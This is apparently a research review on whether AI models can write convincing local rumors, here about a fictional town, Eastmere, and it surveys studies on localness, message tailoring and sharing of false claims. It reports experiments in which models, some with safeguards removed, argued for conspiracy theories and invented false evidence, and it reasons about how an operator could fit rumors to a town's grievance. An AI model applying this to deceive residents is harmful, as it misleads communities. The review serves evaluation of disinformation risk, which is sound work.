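| What gives the writer away | Example from India | Equivalent in Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | The name of a well-known college in Pune, misspelled | The waterworks on the wrong side of the river |
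| Ignorance of how things work | A girl gets a paper ticket on a school bus | Residents complain to the mayor, who has no say over water |
| An unlikely routine | A stroll after work in a park far from home, despite Bangalore's traffic | A mother fetches water before breakfast from a spring two hours away |
| Too much local color | Constant mentions of jasmine | The medieval bridge in every post |
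| A vague general term | "Kolkata fish curry" instead of the name of a dish | "The local river" instead of its name |

A fact-checker would catch the first kind of error but could miss most of the others. Local color is the hardest to catch because every detail may be true. Participants felt that such stories relied on what outsiders know a place for, and one said, "I would say the writer is not from India".

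The models often had the knowledge to avoid these errors but failed to use it when writing. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into separate questions, the models answered 77 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in Indian languages. A quiz like LocalBench may therefore overestimate how well a model can pass for a resident.

Errors were more common where models have less text to learn from. Stories in the languages with the fewest resources had about four times as many errors as stories in English, though many of these were mistakes in language rather than local knowledge. Stories set in towns and villages with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more error than those set in cities of over a million. Models may therefore find it harder to write convincing rumors about small places, even in a country that their training data covers well.

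Counting only errors can favor vague stories. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, 3.5, compared with 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini included nearly twice as many culturally specific items, such as foods, clothes and customs, and got a smaller share of them wrong. Readers also found Gemini's stories more relatable, giving them 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for Llama's. An evaluator should count the local details a text gets right as well as those it gets wrong.

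The 88 percent figure also overstates the difficulty of writing a rumor. The stories were meant to be about 1,000 words long, and a rumor can be much shorter. If errors occur independently and at the same rate per word, a 60-word post would contain about 0.3 errors on average, and about 72 percent of such posts would contain none. The residents were also deliberately looking for errors, unlike people scrolling through a town's Facebook group. And there were no stories by human writers, so we can't tell how many errors a novelist from Delhi would make when writing about a village in Kerala.

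Conversation exposes outsiders more easily, because a resident can ask follow-up questions. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker had people in one county in the American Midwest chat with a partner and then judge whether the partner was local and whether it was human. In 60 chats, the partner was GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 2, posing as a resident. Participants judged the model to be local in 25 of these chats but human in only 14. In at least 11 chats, therefore, the participant thought the partner was a machine but still called it local, so a humanness score cannot substitute for a judgment of localness.

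When two locals chatted with each other, they recognized their partner as local in 38 of 54 judgments, or 70 percent. Locals judged the models to be local in 14 of 30 chats, or 47 percent. The comparison is rough because the human figure includes both partners' judgments, and only one of the two was trying to seem local. Participants became suspicious when a model described places vaguely or offered no personal memories. All three models are now far out of date, so the study's findings about these cues are more useful than its scores.

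### Whether residents reject false stories

Residents might spot an outsider's mistakes and still believe a false claim. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, showed 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities ten genuine articles about South Africa and ten that GPT-4o had altered to include false information. Participants rated each from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The study reports how far each group was from perfect scores, which converts into these average ratings:

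| Readers | Fake articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| Other nationalities | 3.19 | 2.92 |

The South Africans found both the fakes and the true articles more believable than the outsiders did, and the gap between the groups was larger for the true articles. The outsiders rated the fakes 0.27 points above the true articles, while the South Africans rated them only 0.08 points above. The South Africans were more trusting in general and, if anything, slightly better at telling the two apart. Their higher ratings for the fakes therefore don't show that local knowledge makes people easier to fool. But neither group could tell fake from true reliably, and with so few readers and articles, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

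Personal knowledge did not help readers much. The South Africans cited it in 15.5 percent of both their correct and incorrect judgments. People who read South African news more often tended to make more errors on the fakes but fewer on the true articles.

These results support only a limited form of the premise. GPT-4o started from real articles, so South African journalists had already supplied most of the names, places and background. Local readers apparently accept a model's false additions to accurate local reporting. The study does not show that a model could produce the local detail by itself, and a whole country is a much easier setting than one town.

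Other tests that reach beyond American English or use recent events mostly don't ask residents whether they find the text credible. Researchers have built test requests from claims that fact-checkers debunked in the United States and India, but they tested whether models produce disinformation, not whether people in those countries believe it. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), AI models wrote 2,000 false claims linked to 20 events that happened after their training ended. The researchers also ran an experiment with people, but simulated personas rated the credibility of the 2,000 claims. Like a judge model's scores, these ratings would need checking against residents' ratings.

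As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked the residents of a town whether they believe model-written false claims about its current troubles. A test could ask residents whether a text is true and whether its author knows the town. It would mention AI only afterwards, so that they don't read the text looking for signs of a machine. It would also include texts by residents and by human outsiders, since a model's text that seems foreign to readers in Eastmere may seem no more foreign than one by a writer from the next county. Readers could also mark the words that made them doubt the author.

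The evaluator should vary how much local information the model gets. Suppose residents think someone who knows Eastmere wrote 25 percent of the model's texts when it has only the town's name, 40 percent when it can search the web, and 60 percent when it has a page of notes from a resident. If the residents' own texts score 65 percent, the model writes almost as convincingly as they do once it has the information, and it mostly lacks access to local knowledge. If its score stays near 25 percent even with the notes, the model is using the information poorly, as in the Indian stories, and better search would help little.

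## Whether fitting a message to its audience makes it more persuasive

The third premise is that fitting a message to its audience makes it more persuasive. Many experiments are relevant, but most fit messages to personality or demographics rather than to what people in a particular place are angry about.

### Three kinds of fit

Suppose an operator wants people to distrust Eastmere's water company. A message tailored to an anxious personality might dwell on what could go wrong. One tailored to a demographic group, such as parents of young children, might mention baby formula. One tailored to the town's live grievance would have to explain why the water has been brown since spring.

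Age and personality vary among residents, so an operator needs personal data to tailor messages to these traits. The operator can instead use a live grievance that many residents share, which requires no personal data and allows one text to serve the whole town.

Real operators try to fit their messages to their audiences. DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, published articles that accidentally included a model's notes about its instructions. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, quote notes in which the model wrote that an article favored Republicans and Trump. They did not test whether this slant made the stories more persuasive to Republicans.

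Most research on AI persuasion has not tested tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly personalized its messages. Experiments that do personalize messages mostly tailor them to personality, demographics or political views.

### Messages fitted to personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,788 people. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants rated the messages and took a personality test, and the researchers checked whether they preferred messages written for their own traits. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and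 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked best for extraversion and openness to experience, and had no detectable effect for agreeableness.

Most of these tests compared a matched message with one written for a different type of person. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, compared personalized advertisements with generic ones. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip gives a writer more to personalize, and that people may respond more to matching when a purchase is expensive and they want to choose well.

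Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook in two versions, one for people high in openness to experience and one for people low in it. For each model, about 800 people in the UK rated ten advertisements on a five-point scale. The researchers then measured how far each advertisement was from its reader, using standardized openness scores (z) for both:

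mismatch = |z(reader) − z(advertisement)|

Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 for ChatGPT's advertisements and by 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects were smaller than the 0.07 to 0.08 measured for the original advertisements.

Simchon and colleagues argue that even small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade an additional 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they count someone as persuaded if that person rates an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, and they did not measure whether anyone's political opinion changed. They cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlate with attitudes or intentions at 0.41, which leaves over 80 percent of the variation in those outcomes unexplained.

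Telling people that a message is targeted may not make it much less persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) compared targeted with non-targeted political advertisements in three studies. The targeted ones kept their persuasive advantage when a pop-up warned readers about them.

### Messages fitted to demographics and politics

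Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured opinions instead of ratings. In July 2023, GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages for American participants, each on one of four political issues. Most of the 8,587 participants read a message based on one to nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion, party and location. Others read a message based on wrong attributes, a generic message or no message at all. The table shows how many percentage points more each group supported the message's position than people who read no message.

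| Issue | Own attributes | Wrong attributes | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the targeted messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that could be due to chance, but they did significantly worse on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more attributes did not reliably help, and no attribute was more useful than the others.

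Although location was one of the ten attributes, the study did not test messages about local grievances. GPT-4's prompt might include the name of a participant's town, but it contained no news from there, and the four issues, which included NATO, were national or international.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The best arguments on these issues may work for everyone. GPT-4 may have misjudged what people of a given age or religion think, as earlier research had found with other models. Or it may have judged the group's average view correctly but written for a stereotype, which could put off real members of the group.

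Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had worked on the personality experiments, objected that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages and that simple demographics were unlikely to work as well as psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that the personalization may have been too weak. Participants who read a message based on their own attributes were only about 4 points more likely to think it would persuade someone somewhat similar to them. But Hackenburg and Margetts defend their choice of attributes, because party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and campaigns can obtain them. They also say they did not conclude that AI personalization cannot work.

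*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, either with a generic message or with one written using the participant's answers to background questions, including their city and state. The messages moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the personalized ones were not clearly more persuasive than the generic ones.

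Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the main argument of each text. The personalized and generic messages were presented differently, but their main arguments overlapped strongly. This suited the researchers, who wanted to separate the effect of customization from the quality of the argument. But fitting a rumor to Eastmere's grievance would change what the text claims, and their experiment was not designed to measure the effect of such a change.

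### Personal data in conversation

The strongest evidence that personalization makes a message more persuasive comes from debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms against another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

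Compared with debating a person who lacked personal information about the participant, debating GPT-4 with that information raised the participant's odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view by 81 percent. This figure overstates the effect of personalization because it also includes the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 22 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second shows that giving GPT-4 the information raised the odds by about 49 percent. Salvi and colleagues report a P-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 117 percent, so the information may have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

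GPT-4 wrote in about the same style with and without the personal information. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it used the information to choose which issues to raise. If they are right, the gain in persuasiveness came from the substance of the arguments, which is also what an operator would change to fit a rumor to a town.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was a much larger study and found a far smaller effect from personalization. Its experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reports the effect of personalization alongside the effects of other ways to make a model more persuasive.

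| Change | Extra movement of opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to an open model | 2.32 |
| Adding a reward model to a commercial model | 0.63 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

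The reward model is a second model trained on earlier conversations. At each turn it predicts which of at least a dozen possible replies will change the person's mind most, and the system sends that one. The study compared the instruction to use facts and evidence with a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing messages, and none increased persuasion by more than 1 point. The simplest gave the model each participant's initial level of agreement with the position and their written reasons for it. The other methods also used facts such as age, education and party. Telling models to appeal to the audience's core moral values made them less persuasive than the basic prompt did.

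The amount of information a model supplied mattered most. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. The claims did not have to be true, but telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

Giving a model the participants' written reasons is the closest any of these experiments comes to telling it what someone is upset about. If a participant opposed a housing policy because of rising rent, the model could address rent directly. The reasons added little to persuasiveness, which is evidence against a large benefit from knowing people's complaints. However, a model without the written reasons could still learn them during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. A rumor's author cannot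 ask readers anything, so the comparison may understate how much knowing their complaints would improve a rumor.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison can reverse a study's conclusion. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts's targeted messages did 4.7 points better than messages based on the wrong attributes but 2.7 points worse than generic ones. A researcher with only the mismatched messages for comparison would have reported a clear benefit from targeting. Simchon and colleagues had no untargeted version of the AI-written advertisements, and most of Matz and colleagues' tests did not include one either. These comparisons show that well-matched messages do better than badly matched ones, but not whether an operator would do better by tailoring messages than by using generic ones.

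Studies of ratings also tend to find larger effects than studies of opinions or behavior. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of a message, people rated the matched versions as more effective but were not willing to pay or donate detectably more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charity requests in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave. People might likewise rate a tailored rumor as highly plausible without changing their beliefs.

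Conversation alone does not explain the disagreement, because Salvi and colleagues studied conversations, as did *The Levers*, and their results for personalization were very different. *The Levers* found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a single message from it, but this is a benefit of conversation in general, not of tailoring.

How well the writer knows the audience may matter too. In the charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, matched appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. They note that the human writers in the second study addressed their own demographic group, while those in the first addressed several. An operator with no ties to Eastmere would have the harder task of writing for a group they don't belong to.

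Study size explains much of the remaining disagreement. A tailoring gain is a difference between differences, so measuring it takes many readers. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier crossed-design example. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of g points, researchers need about (2.8 × 25 / g)² readers for each of the four average ratings.

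| True gain, in points | Readers per rating | Readers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41 | 164 |
| 5 | 196 | 784 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 0.43 | 26,500 | 106,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many readers. Researchers can reduce that number by also measuring opinions beforehand, as *The Levers* did. If the correlation between opinions before and after is 0.8, detecting the smallest gain in the table requires about 38,000 readers instead of 106,000. This would help less with a new rumor, because residents have no earlier opinion of a claim they have never heard. Researchers could measure residents' trust in the water company beforehand instead, but that trust would probably predict their answers less well.

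The political studies mostly agree once their uncertainty is taken into account. Hackenburg and Margetts's P-value implies that the true difference between targeted and generic messages was probably between −3.6 and +0.9 points. Argyle and colleagues say they could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points. Neither result rules out a gain of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues compared only about 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions. In a study that small, an estimate has to be large to be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too high.

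The best estimate is that personal facts add less than 1 percentage point to a model's effect on political opinions. The models in these political experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may use personal information better, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected that later models and methods would.

### Automatic scores for fit

Other researchers use models instead of readers to grade how well a text appears to fit its audience. In the 2026 study by Macko, each text also had to fit a particular platform (Mastodon, Telegram or X). Among the texts with a target group, 47 percent were graded as having at least some fit to the platform and 37 percent as having at least some fit to the group. The average score across both kinds of fit was 1.52 out of 3 in English, 0.99 in German and 0.60 in Estonian.

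Scores like these can show which models follow an instruction to address an audience, and in which languages. The gap between English and the other languages is probably too large for grading errors to explain fully, but they may explain part of it, since the graders may also be worse at Estonian. Nearly a third of the texts in languages other than English and German contained noise, such as irrelevant or broken passages, so a low score may reflect a generally poor text.

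A text could score high for how well it addresses an audience, such as urban residents, and still argue the opposite of what the operator wanted. When Macko asked for texts opposing a false narrative, the models supported it about as often as they opposed it.

Macko notes that in earlier work, grades from models agreed well with human judgments of the same texts, but the humans, too, were judging whether the texts looked tailored. Obvious tailoring might put readers off. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, people who read a targeted message were 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written it. An evaluator who selected texts by such scores could end up with the ones whose tailoring is too obvious.

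### From individuals to populations

People who worry about tailored rumors often reason from personal targeting to grievances. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A message works better when it fits something about its reader.
2. A live grievance is something about its readers, and they care about it a great deal.
3. So a message that fits a live grievance works better, probably by more than one that fits an age group or a personality type.

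The evidence for the first step is weak, because tailoring a message to personal traits appears to make it only slightly more persuasive. The effect of tailoring to a grievance could still be larger. In the political experiments, the researchers chose the position in advance, and the model could vary only how it argued for it. An operator exploiting a grievance can also choose the claim. Someone who cares only about the brown water may ignore even the best-tailored message about NATO but read anything about the water.

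When a message is tailored to a population rather than an individual, its average advantage also depends on how many people share the grievance. Suppose that a text about the water does 6 points better than a generic text among residents who are angry about it, and 4 points worse among those who are not. If 70 percent are angry, the average advantage is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4, or 3 points. If only 31 percent are angry, the text does 0.9 points worse than the generic one. At least 40 percent must be angry for it to break even. An operator could avoid the loss by sending the text only to angry residents, but would then need personal data after all.

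A message fitted to a grievance that many people share still fits when one of them passes it to another. A message written for an anxious retiree may mean little to the teenage grandson who sees it next, but a message about the brown tap water they both have is relevant to both. Experiments in which each person reads a message alone cannot measure this advantage.

#### Reasons to expect a larger effect

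The rumor research described earlier is the main reason to expect tailoring to grievances to persuade more than tailoring to age or personality. Eastmere's water is important, unclear and worrying, while age and personality at most hint at what matters to someone. The sales experiments loosely support the idea that importance matters, since personalization worked for an expensive trip but had no detectable effect for sneakers. Two products are far too few to establish this.

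A grievance is also easier to get right than a personality. Two of Hackenburg and Margetts's explanations for their result are that GPT-4 misjudged groups or stereotyped them. A model can learn what Eastmere is angry about from the local news or from the operator, without having to guess from its residents' ages.

None of this is direct evidence. The law of rumor describes which subjects produce rumors, not how much a writer gains by choosing one of them. If people in Eastmere already talk mostly about the water, a badly written rumor about it might spread nearly as well as a carefully tailored one.

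#### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

An aggrieved audience may already share the operator's view, which leaves less room for persuasion. If 85 percent of Eastmere's residents distrust the water company, no text can raise that figure by more than 15 points. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, support for renewable energy was very high from the start, and none of the messages had a detectable effect on it. In *The Levers*, a typical conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points overall but by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

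This limit applies more to attitudes than to new claims. Nearly everyone in Eastmere may distrust the company, but if nobody has heard the rumor that its director hid a failed safety test, belief in it starts close to zero. An evaluator who only asked about trust would find almost no effect, even if half the town now believed the rumor. The evaluator therefore has to ask about the specific claim as well as the general attitude.

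People may also be harder to move on subjects they know well or feel strongly about. In a study described in *Sensed but Not Told*, the effect of a model's deceptive arguments varied with how much readers knew about the topic and how involved they were in it. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal information over a human opponent was no longer statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. But the estimated odds of persuasion were still 64 percent higher, and that estimate came from only a third of the debates, so the study does not show that strong opinions protect people. Residents who have followed the dispute since spring may notice that the company has no such director, but they may also be the most eager to believe the story.

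#### Testing both kinds of fit together

None of the experiments above fitted a message to a recent event where its readers lived, so they cannot show which of these considerations is stronger. A direct comparison would test both kinds of fit in one experiment. Residents of Eastmere would read a text about either the water or an equally serious local matter that nobody is upset about. Half of the texts on each subject would also be fitted to the reader's age, politics and personality. The researchers could then compare the gain from the grievance with the gain from personal traits, and check whether combining them adds anything. They would still need readers in a second town, as in any crossed design.

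The texts would also need to contain similar amounts of information. A model with a briefing on Eastmere's water has more facts than one writing about a matter nobody has investigated. If the texts about water contained eight more checkable claims than the others, the pattern in *The Levers* suggests an advantage of about 2.4 points from the information alone, more than five times the gain it found from personalization. That pattern comes from conversations about politics, so the figure for a short rumor could be quite different. Researchers could avoid mistaking this advantage for an effect of the grievance by giving the model equally detailed notes on both subjects and counting the claims in each text before anyone reads it.

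## Believing a false claim and passing it on

The fourth premise is that people who read a story that fits Eastmere's anger will repeat it. Otherwise, the story reaches only its first readers, however well it fits. Testing this premise means distinguishing belief, willingness to share, and actual sharing. Belief is how true a person thinks a claim is. Willingness to share is the person's own prediction that they would repeat it, usually given as a survey answer. Actual sharing is repeating the claim, such as by forwarding a post or telling a neighbor.

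How far a rumor travels depends on how many people repeat it. Suppose two rumors about the water are each planted with 100 people, and everyone who repeats one tells four people who have not heard it. If 80 percent of hearers believe the first rumor but only 10 percent repeat it, each hearer produces an average of 0.4 new hearers, and the fifth round reaches about one new person. If only 30 percent believe the second but 40 percent repeat it, each hearer produces an average of 1.6 new hearers, and the fifth round reaches more than 1,000. A survey that measured only belief would rank the first rumor higher, even though the second spreads further.

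### When belief and sharing come apart

People are often willing to repeat claims they doubt. In two experiments in *Who Shares Fake News?* (2022), participants judged whether 14 headlines, half of them false, were true and indicated which they would share. In the first experiment, they would have shared an average of 2.8 headlines they thought were true and 1.1 they thought were false. In the second, the averages were 3.2 and 1.3. In both, participants thought nearly 30 percent of the headlines they would have shared were false. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, people spread claims they know to be false when they expect social rewards or find the claims interesting or entertaining. Others share out of habit, according to research covered in Popular Science's *The real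 reason people share so much fake news on social media*.

People also choose not to share some claims they believe. Some participants in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) declined to share headlines they believed because the headlines reflected badly on their own party. One explained, "I wouldn't bad mouth Joe Biden". But the most common reason for not sharing was doubt about the claim, so measures of belief and sharing are linked, as they were for the meningitis and sniper rumors described earlier.

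*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of believing false claims and sharing them. In March 2020, the researchers showed 853 American users of Facebook or Twitter 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. They asked one group whether each claim was accurate and another whether they would consider sharing it. They measured discernment, which is the proportion of true headlines that received a "yes" minus the proportion of false ones that did. Someone who would share 9 of the 15 true headlines and 12 of the 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2.

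A headline's truth shifted accuracy answers by 0.66 standard deviations, but sharing answers by only 0.12. For false headlines, 32 percent more people were willing to share than rated the claim accurate. Pennycook and colleagues attribute the gap to inattention. They argue that people can often recognize a falsehood and would rather not spread one, but don't think about accuracy when deciding what to share. In a second experiment, asking participants to judge one unrelated headline beforehand nearly tripled their discernment when sharing, though from a low starting figure. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* pools many such experiments and reports a 10 percent reduction in willingness to share false headlines.

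Part of the gap comes from how researchers word the questions. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, noticed that the accuracy question began "To the best of your knowledge" while the sharing question began "Would you consider". They tested every combination of question and wording on 451 people, mostly German students. The wording made no detectable difference to judgments of accuracy, but people separated true from false better when the sharing question began "To the best of your knowledge". They still did worse than people asked about accuracy, so a smaller gap remained.

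An evaluator in Eastmere shouldn't ask residents whether a rumor is true just before asking whether they would repeat it, because the first question may change their answer to the second. The evaluator can put the two questions to separate groups or ask the sharing question first.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured people's belief and willingness to share after they talked with a model. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again.

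The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards researchers had removed through further training. The second used the standard version, and the third told the standard version to use only accurate information in its arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
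| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was on average about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. But in the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

The false beliefs were easily reversed. After the final questions, the researchers told participants that the model might have lied to them, and a second model rebutted the first model's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. These were the best conditions for a correction, since it came within minutes and addressed the specific claims each person had heard. A water company can at most publish a general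 denial, which many people who heard the rumor will never see.

Telling the model to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds without noticeably weakening its arguments against them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of the standard version's effect, although a fact-checking model classified 91 percent of the theories as false. Costello and colleagues conclude that it misled people by selecting and arranging true statements, much as influential accounts did with the broken voting machines in Arizona. The instruction is useful to a developer who wants a safer chatbot, but an operator would leave it out.

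### What participants would post

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, is the most important for rumors. Each participant talked with one of four newer models, which kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it publicly. Five models scored how far each post argued for or against the theory. Participants counted as willing to post in favor if their post supported the theory and they put the chance of sharing it above 50 percent.

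When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for a theory had much less effect on posts:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Did so | Change in belief | Change in share willing to post in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
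| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so its results don't show how well a cooperative model would do. When GPT-5.2 is included, arguing against a theory has 28 times the effect of arguing for it. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, the ratio is about three.

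None of the three increases in the table is statistically significant, but those for Claude and Grok come very close, with P-values of 0.057 and 0.061. Because both are in the same direction, together they are better evidence than either alone. Most likely, a cooperative model makes people somewhat more willing to post a false theory, by perhaps 4 to 9 points, and this effect is small compared with its effect on their beliefs.

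### Why the posts changed less than the beliefs

A difference in persuasion cannot explain the asymmetry in posts. The three cooperative models shifted belief by an average of 20 points in the direction they argued, whether for or against a theory. The asymmetry also appeared among people whose beliefs had not shifted in that direction.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods is embarrassing. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2022), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, support this with four experiments on 3,656 people. Sharing one fake story among real ones reduced trust in a source more than sharing one real story among fake ones increased it. Someone who has begun to half-believe that the Moon landing was faked still risks their reputation by posting about it, while someone who has begun to doubt that claim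 can drop the subject without that risk.

But concern for reputation could instead lead Eastmere residents to share a rumor. In the five studies in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015), people asked which of two sources knew more tended to choose the one that mentioned a danger. A resident who warns neighbors about the water may look well informed and public-spirited, at least until the warning proves false. The theoretical model in *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) likewise predicts that fake news spreads more when people share to build a reputation than when they care about accuracy. Whether concern for reputation stops a rumor therefore depends on what the audience rewards, and angry residents may reward people for repeating the accusation.

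The task's design may also have discouraged people from posting in favor of the theories. Participants rated how true their theory was just before writing the second post, which could have worked like the accuracy reminders described above. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they had answered the same question in the first round, and people on both sides of the experiment answered it. But the question might still affect someone about to post a dubious claim more than someone about to correct one. Many of those inclined to post in favor may also have been willing to do so at the start. Arguing against the theories lowered the share of people willing to post in favor by 24 points, so at least 24 percent of the group that heard those arguments must have started out willing, even though nobody in the study was a firm believer.

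Participants also often picked famous theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination or the September 11 attacks, which are decades old and familiar to most people's friends. A rumor about this week's tap water is news, would be useful to the neighbors if true, and, unlike those theories, doesn't mark the person who posts it as a conspiracy theorist. The rumor research described earlier gives good reason to expect people to repeat such a rumor more readily, but Costello and colleagues did not test claims of this kind.

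An experiment could separate these explanations by having residents read accurate notices about either the local water or a familiar national controversy. Researchers could tell half of them that their posts would carry their names and the other half that their posts would be anonymous. If using names reduced posting about the controversy but not about the water, concern for reputation would be a weak defense against local rumors.

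### Measuring what people do

The evidence so far rests on people's predictions about their own behavior, which are better for ranking messages than for forecasting what individuals will do. Headlines that survey participants say they would share tend to get more shares on Twitter, as Pennycook and colleagues point out. For individuals, the link can be much weaker. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) asked people whether they would donate their social media data to researchers, then invited them to do so nine months later. The correlation between their answers and whether they donated was 0.28. Donating data differs from passing on a rumor, and nine months is a long delay, so the correlation for rumors might well be higher.

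There is some evidence from real behavior. Pennycook and colleagues cite a large field experiment on Twitter in which subtle reminders about accuracy improved the quality of the political content people shared. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested actions directly, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In their experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with a model about either the petition or something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

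The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to supply information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the techniques. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on attitudes and signing was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the result shows that attitudes are an unreliable guide to action but doesn't establish that the two are unrelated.

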